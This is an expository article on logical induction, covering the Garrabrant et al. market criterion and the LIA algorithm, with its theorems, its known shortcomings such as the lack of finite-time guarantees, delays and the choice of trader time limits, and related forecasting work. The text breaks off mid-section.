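# Known shortcomings and unsolved problems of logical induction

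## What a logical inductor is and what it promises

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one condition that these probabilities should meet. The condition treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money at those prices. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the condition and proves that the condition implies many desirable properties.

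Logical induction deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program but did not see the input may be unsure of the output, and only an observation will help them. If they also know the input, they may still be unsure because they have not worked out what the program does with it. Perhaps it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They can resolve this second kind of uncertainty, the logical kind, by thinking alone.

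Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the digit in position 10^100 as an example of a digit nobody can compute. Most people would give each of its ten values a probability of about one tenth, even though nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians make more refined guesses of the same sort. Before trying any divisors, they can sensibly give a very large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, since about that fraction of the numbers near N are prime.

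### Why ordinary probability theory cannot express this

In probability theory, if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". So P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces P(φ) to 0, so in both cases the rule excludes the sensible answer of one tenth.

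Yuan puts the point more generally. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives logical truths probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, coherence forces every theorem to have probability 1 too. Only undecidable sentences, those that the axioms neither prove nor refute, can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. I. J. Good pointed out this difficulty in 1950. Some later proposals don't require P(A) ≤ P(B) until somebody proves that A implies B, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

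Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the classical defence of coherence, which is an argument about betting. If a person's betting odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that they consider fair but are certain to lose money on. This standard is far too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by considering only bookmakers who compute their bets quickly, and by counting only winnings that grow without limit while the bookmaker's own risk stays finite.

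### Prices, proofs and traders

A market, also called a belief sequence, is a computable sequence P_1, P_2, … in which each P_n gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share of a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ for 75 cents on day n, and the price represents the reasoner's probability for φ on that day.

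The reasoner tries to predict the theorems of a base theory Γ, a set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A deductive process supplies the theorems. It is a computable procedure that has output a finite set D_n of proved sentences by day n and never removes any. In the usual example, D_n is the set of all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

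Valuing a trader's shares before the relevant proofs have appeared requires a definition of what might still be true. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. This requirement is weak enough that some plausible worlds make both "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and "this program outputs 1 on input 7" true, until the deductive process produces something that rules out the combination. It is deliberately weak because a finite computation can check whether truth values for finitely many sentences fit with D_n in this sense, whereas no general procedure can check whether they fit with everything that Γ will ever prove.

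A trader is a rule that fixes, for each day, which shares to buy and sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. In symbols, its strategy for day n has the form

T_n = ξ_1·(φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

Each bracket is one share minus its price, and each ξ is the number of shares bought, negative for a sale. Each ξ is a formula built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking a maximum, and a form of division in which the divisor is always at least 1. A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

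A trader can profit without judging whether a mathematical statement is true. One example trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It profits from any gap between the two prices, whatever φ is about.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process first settles the sentence on day 10. Before day 10, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and the shares are worthless in those worlds. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world.

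| Day | Spent so far (dollars) | Net worth, worst plausible world | Net worth, best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

The trader's net worth never falls below −4.50 dollars in any world that is plausible at the time, and it rises forever. That is what it means to exploit a market. Formally, write W(T) for the value of a portfolio T in a world W. A trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of all numbers

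W(T_1 + … + T_n), for n ≥ 1 and W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound and no upper bound.

A trader can profit in this way without a proof of any sentence it trades. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends five dollars. Once the disjunction is proved, at least one of the two sentences holds in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least ten dollars. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

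A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process. The criterion allows the market finite losses. For example, if a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a thousand days and at a dollar from then on, a trader that bought one share a day would gain only 500 dollars in total and so would not exploit the market.

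### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They do so by constructing an algorithm with three parts, which they call LIA (for "logical induction algorithm").

The algorithm begins by putting traders on a budget. Given a trader and a whole number b, it scales down each day's trades as needed to keep the trader's net worth from dropping below −b dollars in any plausible world. If b is large enough, this leaves an exploiting trader's trades unchanged, because its possible losses are already bounded.

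Next it pools all the traders into one. A program can list every efficiently computable trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each listed program runs for as many steps as its polynomial allows and makes no trade if it has not finished. Trader number k joins the pool on day k, and the copy of it with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), so the third trader on a budget of five dollars has its trades divided by 256. With these weights, all the possible losses together come to at most two dollars. If any single trader could earn without limit, the pool would also exploit the market, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's earnings.

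The last part sets the prices. On day n the algorithm uses the pool's strategy to search for prices at which that day's trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, which keeps the pool's total gain below one dollar. The pool therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader does either.

Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence χ that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at every price. Below 50 cents χ is true, so buying wins, and at 50 cents or above χ is false, so selling wins. A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. If it buys one share at 40 cents and sells one at 60, there is a price in between at which it does nothing.

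With many sentences at once, the argument uses Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point the map doesn't move. The map used here adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the pool would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the pool either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money. LIA then searches through rational prices until it finds some that are close enough. Oscar Cunningham, who sketched the construction in a comment on Yuan's post, noted that the pool is computable but not efficiently computable. The market needs far more computation than any of the traders it defends against.

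### What follows from the criterion

The main theorems hold for every logical inductor. Most are proved by supposing that the prices lack the claimed property and then describing a trader who would get rich.

For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) converges to a limit P_∞(φ), called the limiting belief, as the day n goes to infinity. If a price kept swinging back and forth across a gap of ten cents, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make ten cents on each swing. In the full proof, the trader must also cap the number of shares it holds. Otherwise it might buy ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, each time risking more than it has ever earned.

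The limiting beliefs are coherent. P_∞ gives every theorem of Γ probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and the probability of a disjunction of mutually exclusive sentences is the sum of their probabilities. The limit therefore has the logical omniscience that ordinary probability theory requires from the start. For provable sentences, this limit is easy to reach by assigning every sentence probability 0 and raising each theorem to 1 when its proof is found. Logical inductors are interesting because of how they behave before the proofs are found.

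The central result about provable sentences is provability induction. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a sequence of theorems that some program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs may be. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Γ cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, running the program proves the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may last until day 2^n or far beyond. The sentence itself can be written down quickly, so for large enough n its price is close to 1 by day n, long before the run has finished. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to about 1, even while nobody knows which of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas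 to start trusting the next ones.

One theorem covers sentences that follow no usable pattern. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, each of which Γ proves or refutes. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if true sentences have limiting frequency p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even if the rule can consult the market's prices. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches p. This gives the sensible answer about π. Let φ_n claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows extremely fast with n. If no efficient rule can predict those digits, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 10 cents. Later, when the digit becomes known, the price of that particular sentence moves to 0 or 1. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable and does not prove it.

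Logical inductors are also non-dogmatic about undecidable sentences. If Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) is below 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) is above 0. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence φ fell towards 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls below a half, 25 cents on another when it falls below a quarter, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The limiting probability of an unrefuted sentence is at least a constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence, so the lower bound is higher for simpler sentences.

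Conditioning a logical inductor on a further axiom yields a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. P_∞ also predicts an unknown string of bits at least as well, up to a constant factor, as the universal semimeasure, an uncomputable ideal predictor from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction.

It is less clear how much of real mathematical judgment this covers. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that mathematicians form beliefs about conjectures largely by analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who coauthored the paper, replied that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, then presumably a polynomial-time algorithm can use it to trade, and the market's probabilities must become at least as accurate as those guesses. He gave the example of two sequences of hard sentences that are usually true or false together, where the prices would come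 to reflect the correlation. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians care about can be written as two matching lists of sentences. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and relied instead on the more general argument. That argument is strong for the long run, but it assumes that a fast program could carry out the mathematician's procedure.

### A partial solution

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the criterion with two of them in mind, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed from it. Another is that belief in a universal statement should approach certainty as the instances seen approach all instances. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can achieve that, which leaves four of the seventeen properties.

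The authors are modest about the result. They call it a "partial solution" in the 2016 paper, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, use the phrase again. The longer paper describes LIA as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It closes with the four remaining properties as open problems:

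- Decision rationality: there is no way to point the algorithm at one question that matters for a decision and have it spend its computing time on the sentences that bear on that question.
- Counterfactual questions about mathematics: nothing guarantees sensible answers about what would follow if a refuted statement were true, since the limiting probability of such a statement is 0.
- Old evidence: the algorithm finds new ways to use known facts only by running through all efficient methods of detecting patterns, which gives no real account of how a reasoner invents a theory that explains them.
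- Efficiency: LIA is much too slow to use, and the paper leaves it to experiment whether faster methods built on the same idea would respect logical patterns in practice.

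## What is guaranteed by a given date

The theorems about logical inductors describe what prices do as the number of days goes to infinity. Anyone who uses a price uses it on a particular day, and the logical induction criterion places no condition on any particular day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues often write that a logical inductor learns something "in a timely manner", but they mean only that for every ε > 0 there is some day N after which P_n(φ_n) stays within ε of the right value. They set no limit on how large N may be.

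### Any finite stretch of prices is allowed

If two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations, and illustrate it by setting every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23. The market then gives probability 0 to both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation on that day, but it is still a logical inductor.

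This is because exploitation requires gains with no upper bound. On day 23 a trader could buy a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and end up a million dollars richer, and another trader could buy a billion. But any one trader orders a finite number of shares that day, so it makes a finite amount from the market's mistake. If its gains over all the other days are bounded above, its total gains are too.

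The proof has to account for traders that look up old prices. For example, a trader might buy, every day, a number of shares equal to the day-23 price of some sentence. If that price is changed to 0, the trader never trades again. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore take a trader that exploits one of the two markets and rewrite its program so that it uses that market's prices for the altered days as constants. After the last altered day, the rewritten trader makes the same trades against the second market as the original made against the first. The two traders' net worths never differ by more than a fixed amount, so if one exploits its market, the other does too.

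A market can set arbitrary prices for any finite number of days, even 10^100, and still meet the logical induction criterion if it then uses the prices of a logical inductor. So no theorem about all logical inductors can exclude any price for any sentence on any given day. For instance, non-dogmatism holds only for the limiting beliefs, and on a given day a logical inductor may be certain of something that nobody has proved.

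Although LIA isn't designed to produce bad prices, it gives infinitely many theorems a price of 0 every day. It gives a price above 0 only to sentences that its pool of traders trades that day, and there are finitely many of those.

### No computable deadline

A weaker guarantee would be a deadline computable from the sentence. Let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem, and any number otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable f does this for any logical inductor over a theory that, like PA, can represent computations. They show that such an f could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do for these theories.

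Given a sentence φ, the method runs two searches side by side:

- The proof search goes through all proofs from the axioms. If it finds a proof of φ, the answer is "theorem".
- The price search goes through all pairs of whole numbers b and n, looking for a pair with n > f(φ, 1/b) and P_n(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b. If it finds one, the answer is "not a theorem".

A program can carry out both searches, because f and the market are computable. If φ is a theorem, the proof search eventually succeeds and the price search never does, because f is defined so that the price is above 1 − 1/b on every day the price search checks.

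If φ is not a theorem, the proof search runs forever, but the price search succeeds. By non-dogmatism, the limiting belief P_∞(φ) is below 1. If it is 0.97, for example, the price eventually stays below 0.98, so with b = 50 every sufficiently large n satisfies the two conditions. Exactly one search ends in each case, and its answer is correct. If the theory proves only truths about the whole numbers, applying this method to sentences of the form "program M halts" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

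The same argument rules out a general deadline for provability induction, the theorem that P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems. If φ is a theorem, then φ, φ, φ, … is such a sequence, so a computable formula for how long the probabilities take to get close to 1 would give f as a special case.

This result is only a limited objection to logical induction, because the proof applies to any computable sequence of prices in which the prices of theorems go to 1 and those of non-theorems have limits below 1. For example, the trivial method that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof has no computable deadline either. The result also does not rule out computable deadlines for narrower classes of sentences whose truth a program can already decide, such as sums of specific numbers.

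### A ceiling on profits in LIA

LIA satisfies more than the logical induction criterion requires. Garrabrant and colleagues use the budgets and weights of its pool of traders only to show that no trader's gains are unbounded, but two of their lemmas together imply a dollar limit on each trader's gains.

Fix a day and a world that is plausible on that day. Let F be the net worth of the pool in that world, and let B be the net worth of the copy of trader k with budget b, which starts trading on day k. That copy has weight 2^(−k−b) in the pool, and the other copies together can lose at most two dollars, so

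F ≥ 2^(−k−b)·B − 2.

LIA's prices keep F below one dollar. Putting the two together gives 2^(−k−b)·B < 3, or

B < 3·2^(k+b).

For trader number 20 with a budget of one dollar, the ceiling on profit is 3·2^21 = 6,291,456 dollars. Suppose this trader looks for theorems that the market prices at 90 cents. It buys one share, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and only then buys another. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, so the budget never restricts it. Each purchase earns 10 cents, so it can make at most about 63 million purchases before this mispricing has to stop.

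| Trader number (budget $1) | Ceiling on gains (dollars) | Purchases at a gain of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 120 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| 20 | 6,291,456 | about 63 million |
| 100 | about 7.6 × 10^30 | about 7.6 × 10^31 |

These figures are too favorable to LIA in one respect. In a list of all programs ordered by length, the 100-bit programs come after about 2^100 others, so a trader that does anything clever probably has a number far beyond 100. The order of the list is a choice, and it acts as a hidden prior.

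In another respect they are too harsh, because they assume a trader that buys one share at a time, and a trader can grow its wealth faster by reinvesting. It could start with one dollar and always buy as many shares as it has dollars. At 90 cents a share, each proof would multiply its wealth by 1.1. After 165 purchases it would have about 6.8 million dollars, which is over the ceiling. So if this trader were number 20, it could make at most 164 purchases, compared with 63 million for the trader that buys one share at a time. The number of purchases a reinvesting trader can make grows only roughly in proportion to k, even though the ceiling in dollars grows exponentially with k.

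The weights also shrink faster than they need to. The numbers 1/(k(k+1)) add up to 1, as the numbers 2^(−k) do, and with them the same argument gives trader 20 a ceiling of 2,520 dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than efficiency, so the size of these constants is not a serious objection to the approach.

A ceiling of this kind also suggests a stricter criterion, requiring a market to keep each trader's gains below a stated number. Ruining day 23 would then no longer be harmless, because the market would fail the criterion if any trader bought more free shares of "1 + 1 = 2" than its ceiling allowed.

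### Waiting for proofs

Even a low ceiling on the errors does not determine when they occur. Until the deductive process settles a sentence, money spent on it counts as lost in some plausible world. A trader with a fixed budget can tie up only a limited amount of money this way, and once it reaches that limit, it has to wait for proofs before it can buy again.

Suppose that the proof of φ_n arrives on day 2^n, and that the market prices every φ_n at 90 cents on day n. The cautious trader buys φ_1 on day 1 and collects on day 2. Its next purchases go as follows:

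| Purchase | Day bought | Day of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 16 |
| 4th | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5th | 65,536 | 2^65,536, a number of 19,729 digits |

When the fifth proof arrives, the trader has made 50 cents. The market has been wrong about φ_n every day up to then, yet the trader is still far below even the limit of 164 purchases. The limit restricts how often this trader can buy, so mistakes the market makes while the trader's money is tied up don't count towards it. Spreading the dollar over many small bets helps only a little, since the total at risk must still stay within the budget.

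Knowing how long the proofs will take doesn't help either. Even if the market prices these sentences correctly for the first 10^100 days, the ceiling allows all of the errors to come later. Provability induction still holds, because the errors eventually stop. Its proof relies on a trader much like this one, which never holds more than one share in sentences that haven't been proved yet.

### Learning from late answers

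In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied the effect of such delays in a simpler setting, where the right probabilities are known. Forecasters predict a series of fair coin tosses, so the best forecast is always 0.5. They predict the first toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see the result of each toss only after making all their predictions about it.

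If we score each prediction by its squared error, a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. A gambler who is always certain of heads scores 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. Suppose the first three tosses are tails, the fourth is heads and the fifth is tails.

| After toss | Predictions so far | Loss of the 0.5 forecaster | Loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
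| 4 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The latest toss always accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions to date, so one lucky toss outweighs the gambler's whole earlier record, and the lead never stops changing.

Online learning, the study of forecasts made one round at a time, usually measures a forecaster by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best competitor in hindsight. If we add a second gambler who is always certain of tails, then after every toss one of the two gamblers has a very good record. To keep up with both, a forecaster would have to lean towards the correct side on every toss, and with fair coins it will fail infinitely often. Each failure leaves it behind one of the gamblers by at least 15% of the largest possible loss. Average regret therefore can't go to zero for any forecaster, however much computing power it has.

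Logic contains sequences of the same shape. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in a block states that the same very distant digit of π is even. If nobody can predict those digits, the right price is 50 cents, and they prove that a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents under a suitable definition of unpredictability. The inductor's track record will still usually look terrible, because the latest block is either all true or all false. On a sequence like this, the market's average bias is guaranteed only to return near zero infinitely often. It converges to zero on sparser selections of sentences, where a fast program can work out each answer before the market has to price the next sentence.

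EvOp, an algorithm by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, uses the same idea. It compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced so that each result arrives before the next prediction is due. The gambler then gets one bet per toss and gains nothing by repeating it. If some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities, and the outcomes it predicts all become known eventually, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

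EvOp may take a very long time to learn. For a finite list of forecasters who keep disagreeing with one another, let g describe how long results take to arrive and h how long it takes until the forecasters next disagree. The bound on EvOp's learning time comes from starting with 1 and repeatedly applying g and then h. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the permitted chance of failure. If g(n) = 2^n, five repetitions reach day 2^65,536, even if the forecasters disagree all the time. The authors write that calling these bounds "weak" is an understatement. When the outcomes are the outputs of arbitrary programs, there is no bound, because some programs never halt and g is therefore infinite.

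The coin example is strong evidence that the difficulty comes from the problem of late answers itself and would affect any rival to logical induction. The bound for EvOp is weaker evidence because it shows only how slow one algorithm might be and does not rule out a faster one.

### The comparison with Solomonoff

Garrabrant and colleagues reply to worries about practicality by comparing their work with Solomonoff's theory of induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but statisticians and machine learning researchers commonly use its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complex ones, and it often works well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will provide a similar recipe for uncertainty about logic.

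The historical argument is a little loose, since a recipe can be common without having come from Solomonoff. The mathematical comparison is more informative. Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of total error, but this bound doesn't determine when the errors occur either. A sequence can be all zeros for 10^100 steps and then switch to ones, and the predictor will mispredict the switch.

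But in Solomonoff's setting each bit is revealed before the next forecast, so a limit on the total number of errors gives a guarantee by a given date. If a predictor can make at most 164 serious errors in total, then at most 1% of its first 16,400 forecasts can be seriously wrong, whatever the sequence. LIA's limit of 164 purchases gives no such guarantee when proofs take until day 2^n, because the market can be wrong every day and still be only on its fifth purchase.

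The comparison therefore supports logical induction most when answers come quickly, and least when the market is supposed to predict answers further and further ahead of their proofs, which is the case Garrabrant and colleagues emphasise most.

### Bounds that do hold at a finite date

Defensive forecasting, a close relative of LIA, does have guarantees for a finite number of rounds. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it in the 2000s. Like LIA, it picks each forecast so that a continuous betting strategy can't profit from that forecast. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use it to derive simple, near-optimal algorithms for calibration, prediction with expert advice and other online learning problems. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) applies the idea to boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

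A basic version of the argument is short. In each round the forecaster announces a probability p, and then an outcome y arrives, which is 0 or 1. Choose m tests for bias. In each round, test i has a weight w_i between −1 and 1 that may depend continuously on p. One test might have weight 1 in even-numbered rounds and 0 in odd ones, and another might have a high weight only when p is close to 0.8. Let R_i be the sum of w_i·(y − p) over the rounds so far, which is the bias that test i has found. Before each forecast, consider

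S(p) = R_1·w_1(p) + … + R_m·w_m(p).

If some p makes S(p) zero, the forecaster announces that p. Otherwise S has the same sign everywhere, because it is continuous. The forecaster then announces 1 if S is positive and 0 if S is negative. In all three cases S(p)·(y − p) is at most 0, whatever y turns out to be.

In that round, the sum R_1² + … + R_m² changes by 2·S(p)·(y − p), which is never positive, plus a remainder of at most m. After T rounds the sum is at most m·T, so the average bias |R_i|/T on any test is at most √(m/T). With 100 tests and a million rounds, this bound is 0.01. It holds wherever the outcomes come from, even if an opponent chooses them to increase the bias.

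The guarantee assumes that the forecaster knows R_1, …, R_m before each forecast, and so knows all the earlier outcomes. If every outcome arrives d rounds late, the forecaster can run d + 1 copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy sees the outcome of its last forecast before making the next. The bound becomes √(m·(d+1)/T), so a delay of 99 rounds weakens the guarantee in the example from 0.01 to 0.1. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor likewise note that much better bounds than theirs are possible when the expected delay is finite. But if the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 2^n, the delay soon exceeds the number of rounds played, and the bound rises above 1, which any forecaster satisfies.

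Undecidable sentences are also never proved or disproved, so there is no outcome to score their prices against. A market can still learn something about them, because traders can profit when the prices of related sentences are inconsistent, but the calculation above doesn't account for this.

The bound also concerns averages. It would guarantee that, across a million questions, forecasts near 0.8 were right about 80% of the time, but it would be of little use to someone who needs to know about one particular digit of π by tomorrow.

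### The cost of a day

A day in this theory is a stage of the computation and has no fixed length. Even a good guarantee for day 100 would be of little use if LIA took longer than the age of the universe to reach that day.

The search for prices alone can take a very long time. Suppose the pool trades only 20 sentences and LIA tries only prices in whole cents. There are then 101^20 (about 10^40) combinations of prices, and LIA may have to check each one against about a million assignments of true and false to the 20 sentences. The amount that the pool may gain also halves every day, so whole cents soon become too coarse. The exact running time depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the rational numbers, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify. They expect a trade-off between the time a market spends on each day and the number of days its prices need to converge, but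 do not quantify it.

To experiment with a practical version, they suggest choosing a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, whose running time is constant or proportional to n. A standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess by small steps, would then look for prices at which these traders nearly stop trading. Given the delay bounds, a good starting point would probably be a domain where a checker can settle each question within a fixed number of rounds.

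## Which trading strategies count

A logical inductor is guaranteed to be safe only from a chosen class of traders. The standard definition uses the class of traders that run in polynomial time. A trader that needs 2^n steps to work out its orders for day n may make unlimited money from a market that still counts as a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the polynomial-time limit as a convention. A stricter limit, such as a fixed multiple of n² steps, would give what they call "dumber" but faster inductors, and a looser limit would give smarter but slower ones. In their shorter account, they say that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition".

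*Logical Induction* uses polynomial-time trading strategies mainly because a polynomial of a polynomial is again a polynomial. This matters because the paper's results arbitrarily pair the nth sentence with the nth day. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then so is φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, …. Provability induction applies to that sequence too, so the price of φ_(n²) on day n also approaches 1.

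This argument fails for linear-time traders. If writing down φ_n takes about n steps, writing down φ_(n²) takes about n² steps, which is more than a linear-time trader has on day n.

The market may also miss patterns. Suppose a yes-or-no calculation takes about n² steps on input n and has no shortcut. A polynomial-time trader can work out the answer for input 1,000 on day 1,000, so the prices of a polynomial-time inductor must approach the right answers as n grows. A linear-time trader can write down the question that day but can't answer it until around day 1,000,000. If the answers follow no simpler pattern, a market that only has to withstand linear-time traders may price each one at 50 cents until those traders can compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that such a market would lose some desirable properties, but point out that the method of combining traders would stay the same.

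The form of the trades is flexible too, as long as the formulas that traders use are continuous, quick to write down and rich enough to pick out a variety of mistakes in the prices. In one variation that Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, traders see random truth values instead of prices, and a sentence priced at 70 cents comes out true 70% of the time.

### Why the market must be slower than its traders

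A limit on traders' running time that is polynomial in the day number means little on its own, because a day can contain any amount of computation. On day 100, a trader that runs in n³ steps uses a million steps, while a market that needs 2^n steps to find that day's prices uses about 10^30.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader with enough time to compute P_n(χ_n) itself could buy one share if the result was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. Its order would be a fixed number rather than a function of the market's prices, so the continuity requirement wouldn't rule it out. The trader would make at least 50 cents on every sentence, and it could repeat this forever at bounded risk by waiting for each sentence to be settled before betting again.

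If the base theory can express such sentences, no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) approaches 50 cents. The price ends up so close that efficient traders can't tell whether it is above or below that value.

The size of the gap is still arbitrary. The criterion sets no upper limit on the market's computation and doesn't require the market to use it well. LIA may spend far more time searching for prices than it would need to compute a distant digit of π, and still price each possible value at about 10 cents because none of its traders can compute the digit within its time limit.

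### Exponential-time traders on a sparser calendar

Scott Garrabrant proved that every polynomial-time logical inductor contains an exponential-time one. His construction keeps only the prices for days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), renumbers them as days 1, 2, 3, ..., and samples the deductive process on the same days. No trader that needs at most c·2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c, can exploit the resulting prices.

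The proof turns an exponential-time trader that exploits the sparse market into a trader that exploits the original. On day 2^(2^n) of the original market, the new trader places the order that the exponential-time trader would place on day n of the sparse market, and it does nothing on all other days. It has enough time to compute each order because 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds c·2^(n^c), however large c is. The table shows this for a trader that needs 2^(n²) steps.

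| Day in the sparse market | Day in the original market | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 34 million |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 69 billion |

The new trader's holdings don't change on skipped days, and any world that is plausible on a skipped day was also plausible on the last trading day, because the deductive process never withdraws a theorem. Skipped days therefore can't add to its possible losses, which stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. No polynomial-time trader can achieve this against the original market, so no exponential-time trader can exploit the sparse one.

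The same argument works for other time limits if the selected days are far enough apart. To that extent, choosing polynomial time is just choosing how often to look at the market.

But this removes only part of the arbitrariness. Day 5 of the sparse market is day 4.3 billion of the original, so the theorem doesn't improve the prices that anyone gets from a given amount of computation. It also doesn't provide an exponential-time inductor over the original deductive process, because the sampled process outputs theorems much faster. In the usual example, the sampled process has output every theorem with a proof of up to 4.3 billion characters by its fifth day. The converse also fails, because a market could have excellent prices on the sampled days (4, 16, 256 and so on) and nonsense on the days between, so its prices might never converge.

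### The average of two logical inductors

If two forecasters disagree and we don't know which to trust, we might average their probabilities. The average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process need not be a logical inductor, even though the average of two coherent probability assignments is coherent.

To see this, let P be any logical inductor over PA, and let χ_n again be true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below 50 cents. Let f(n) be the number of steps it takes to compute P_n(χ_n). Let Q be a second market, built like LIA but with all traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These include all polynomial-time traders, so Q is also a logical inductor.

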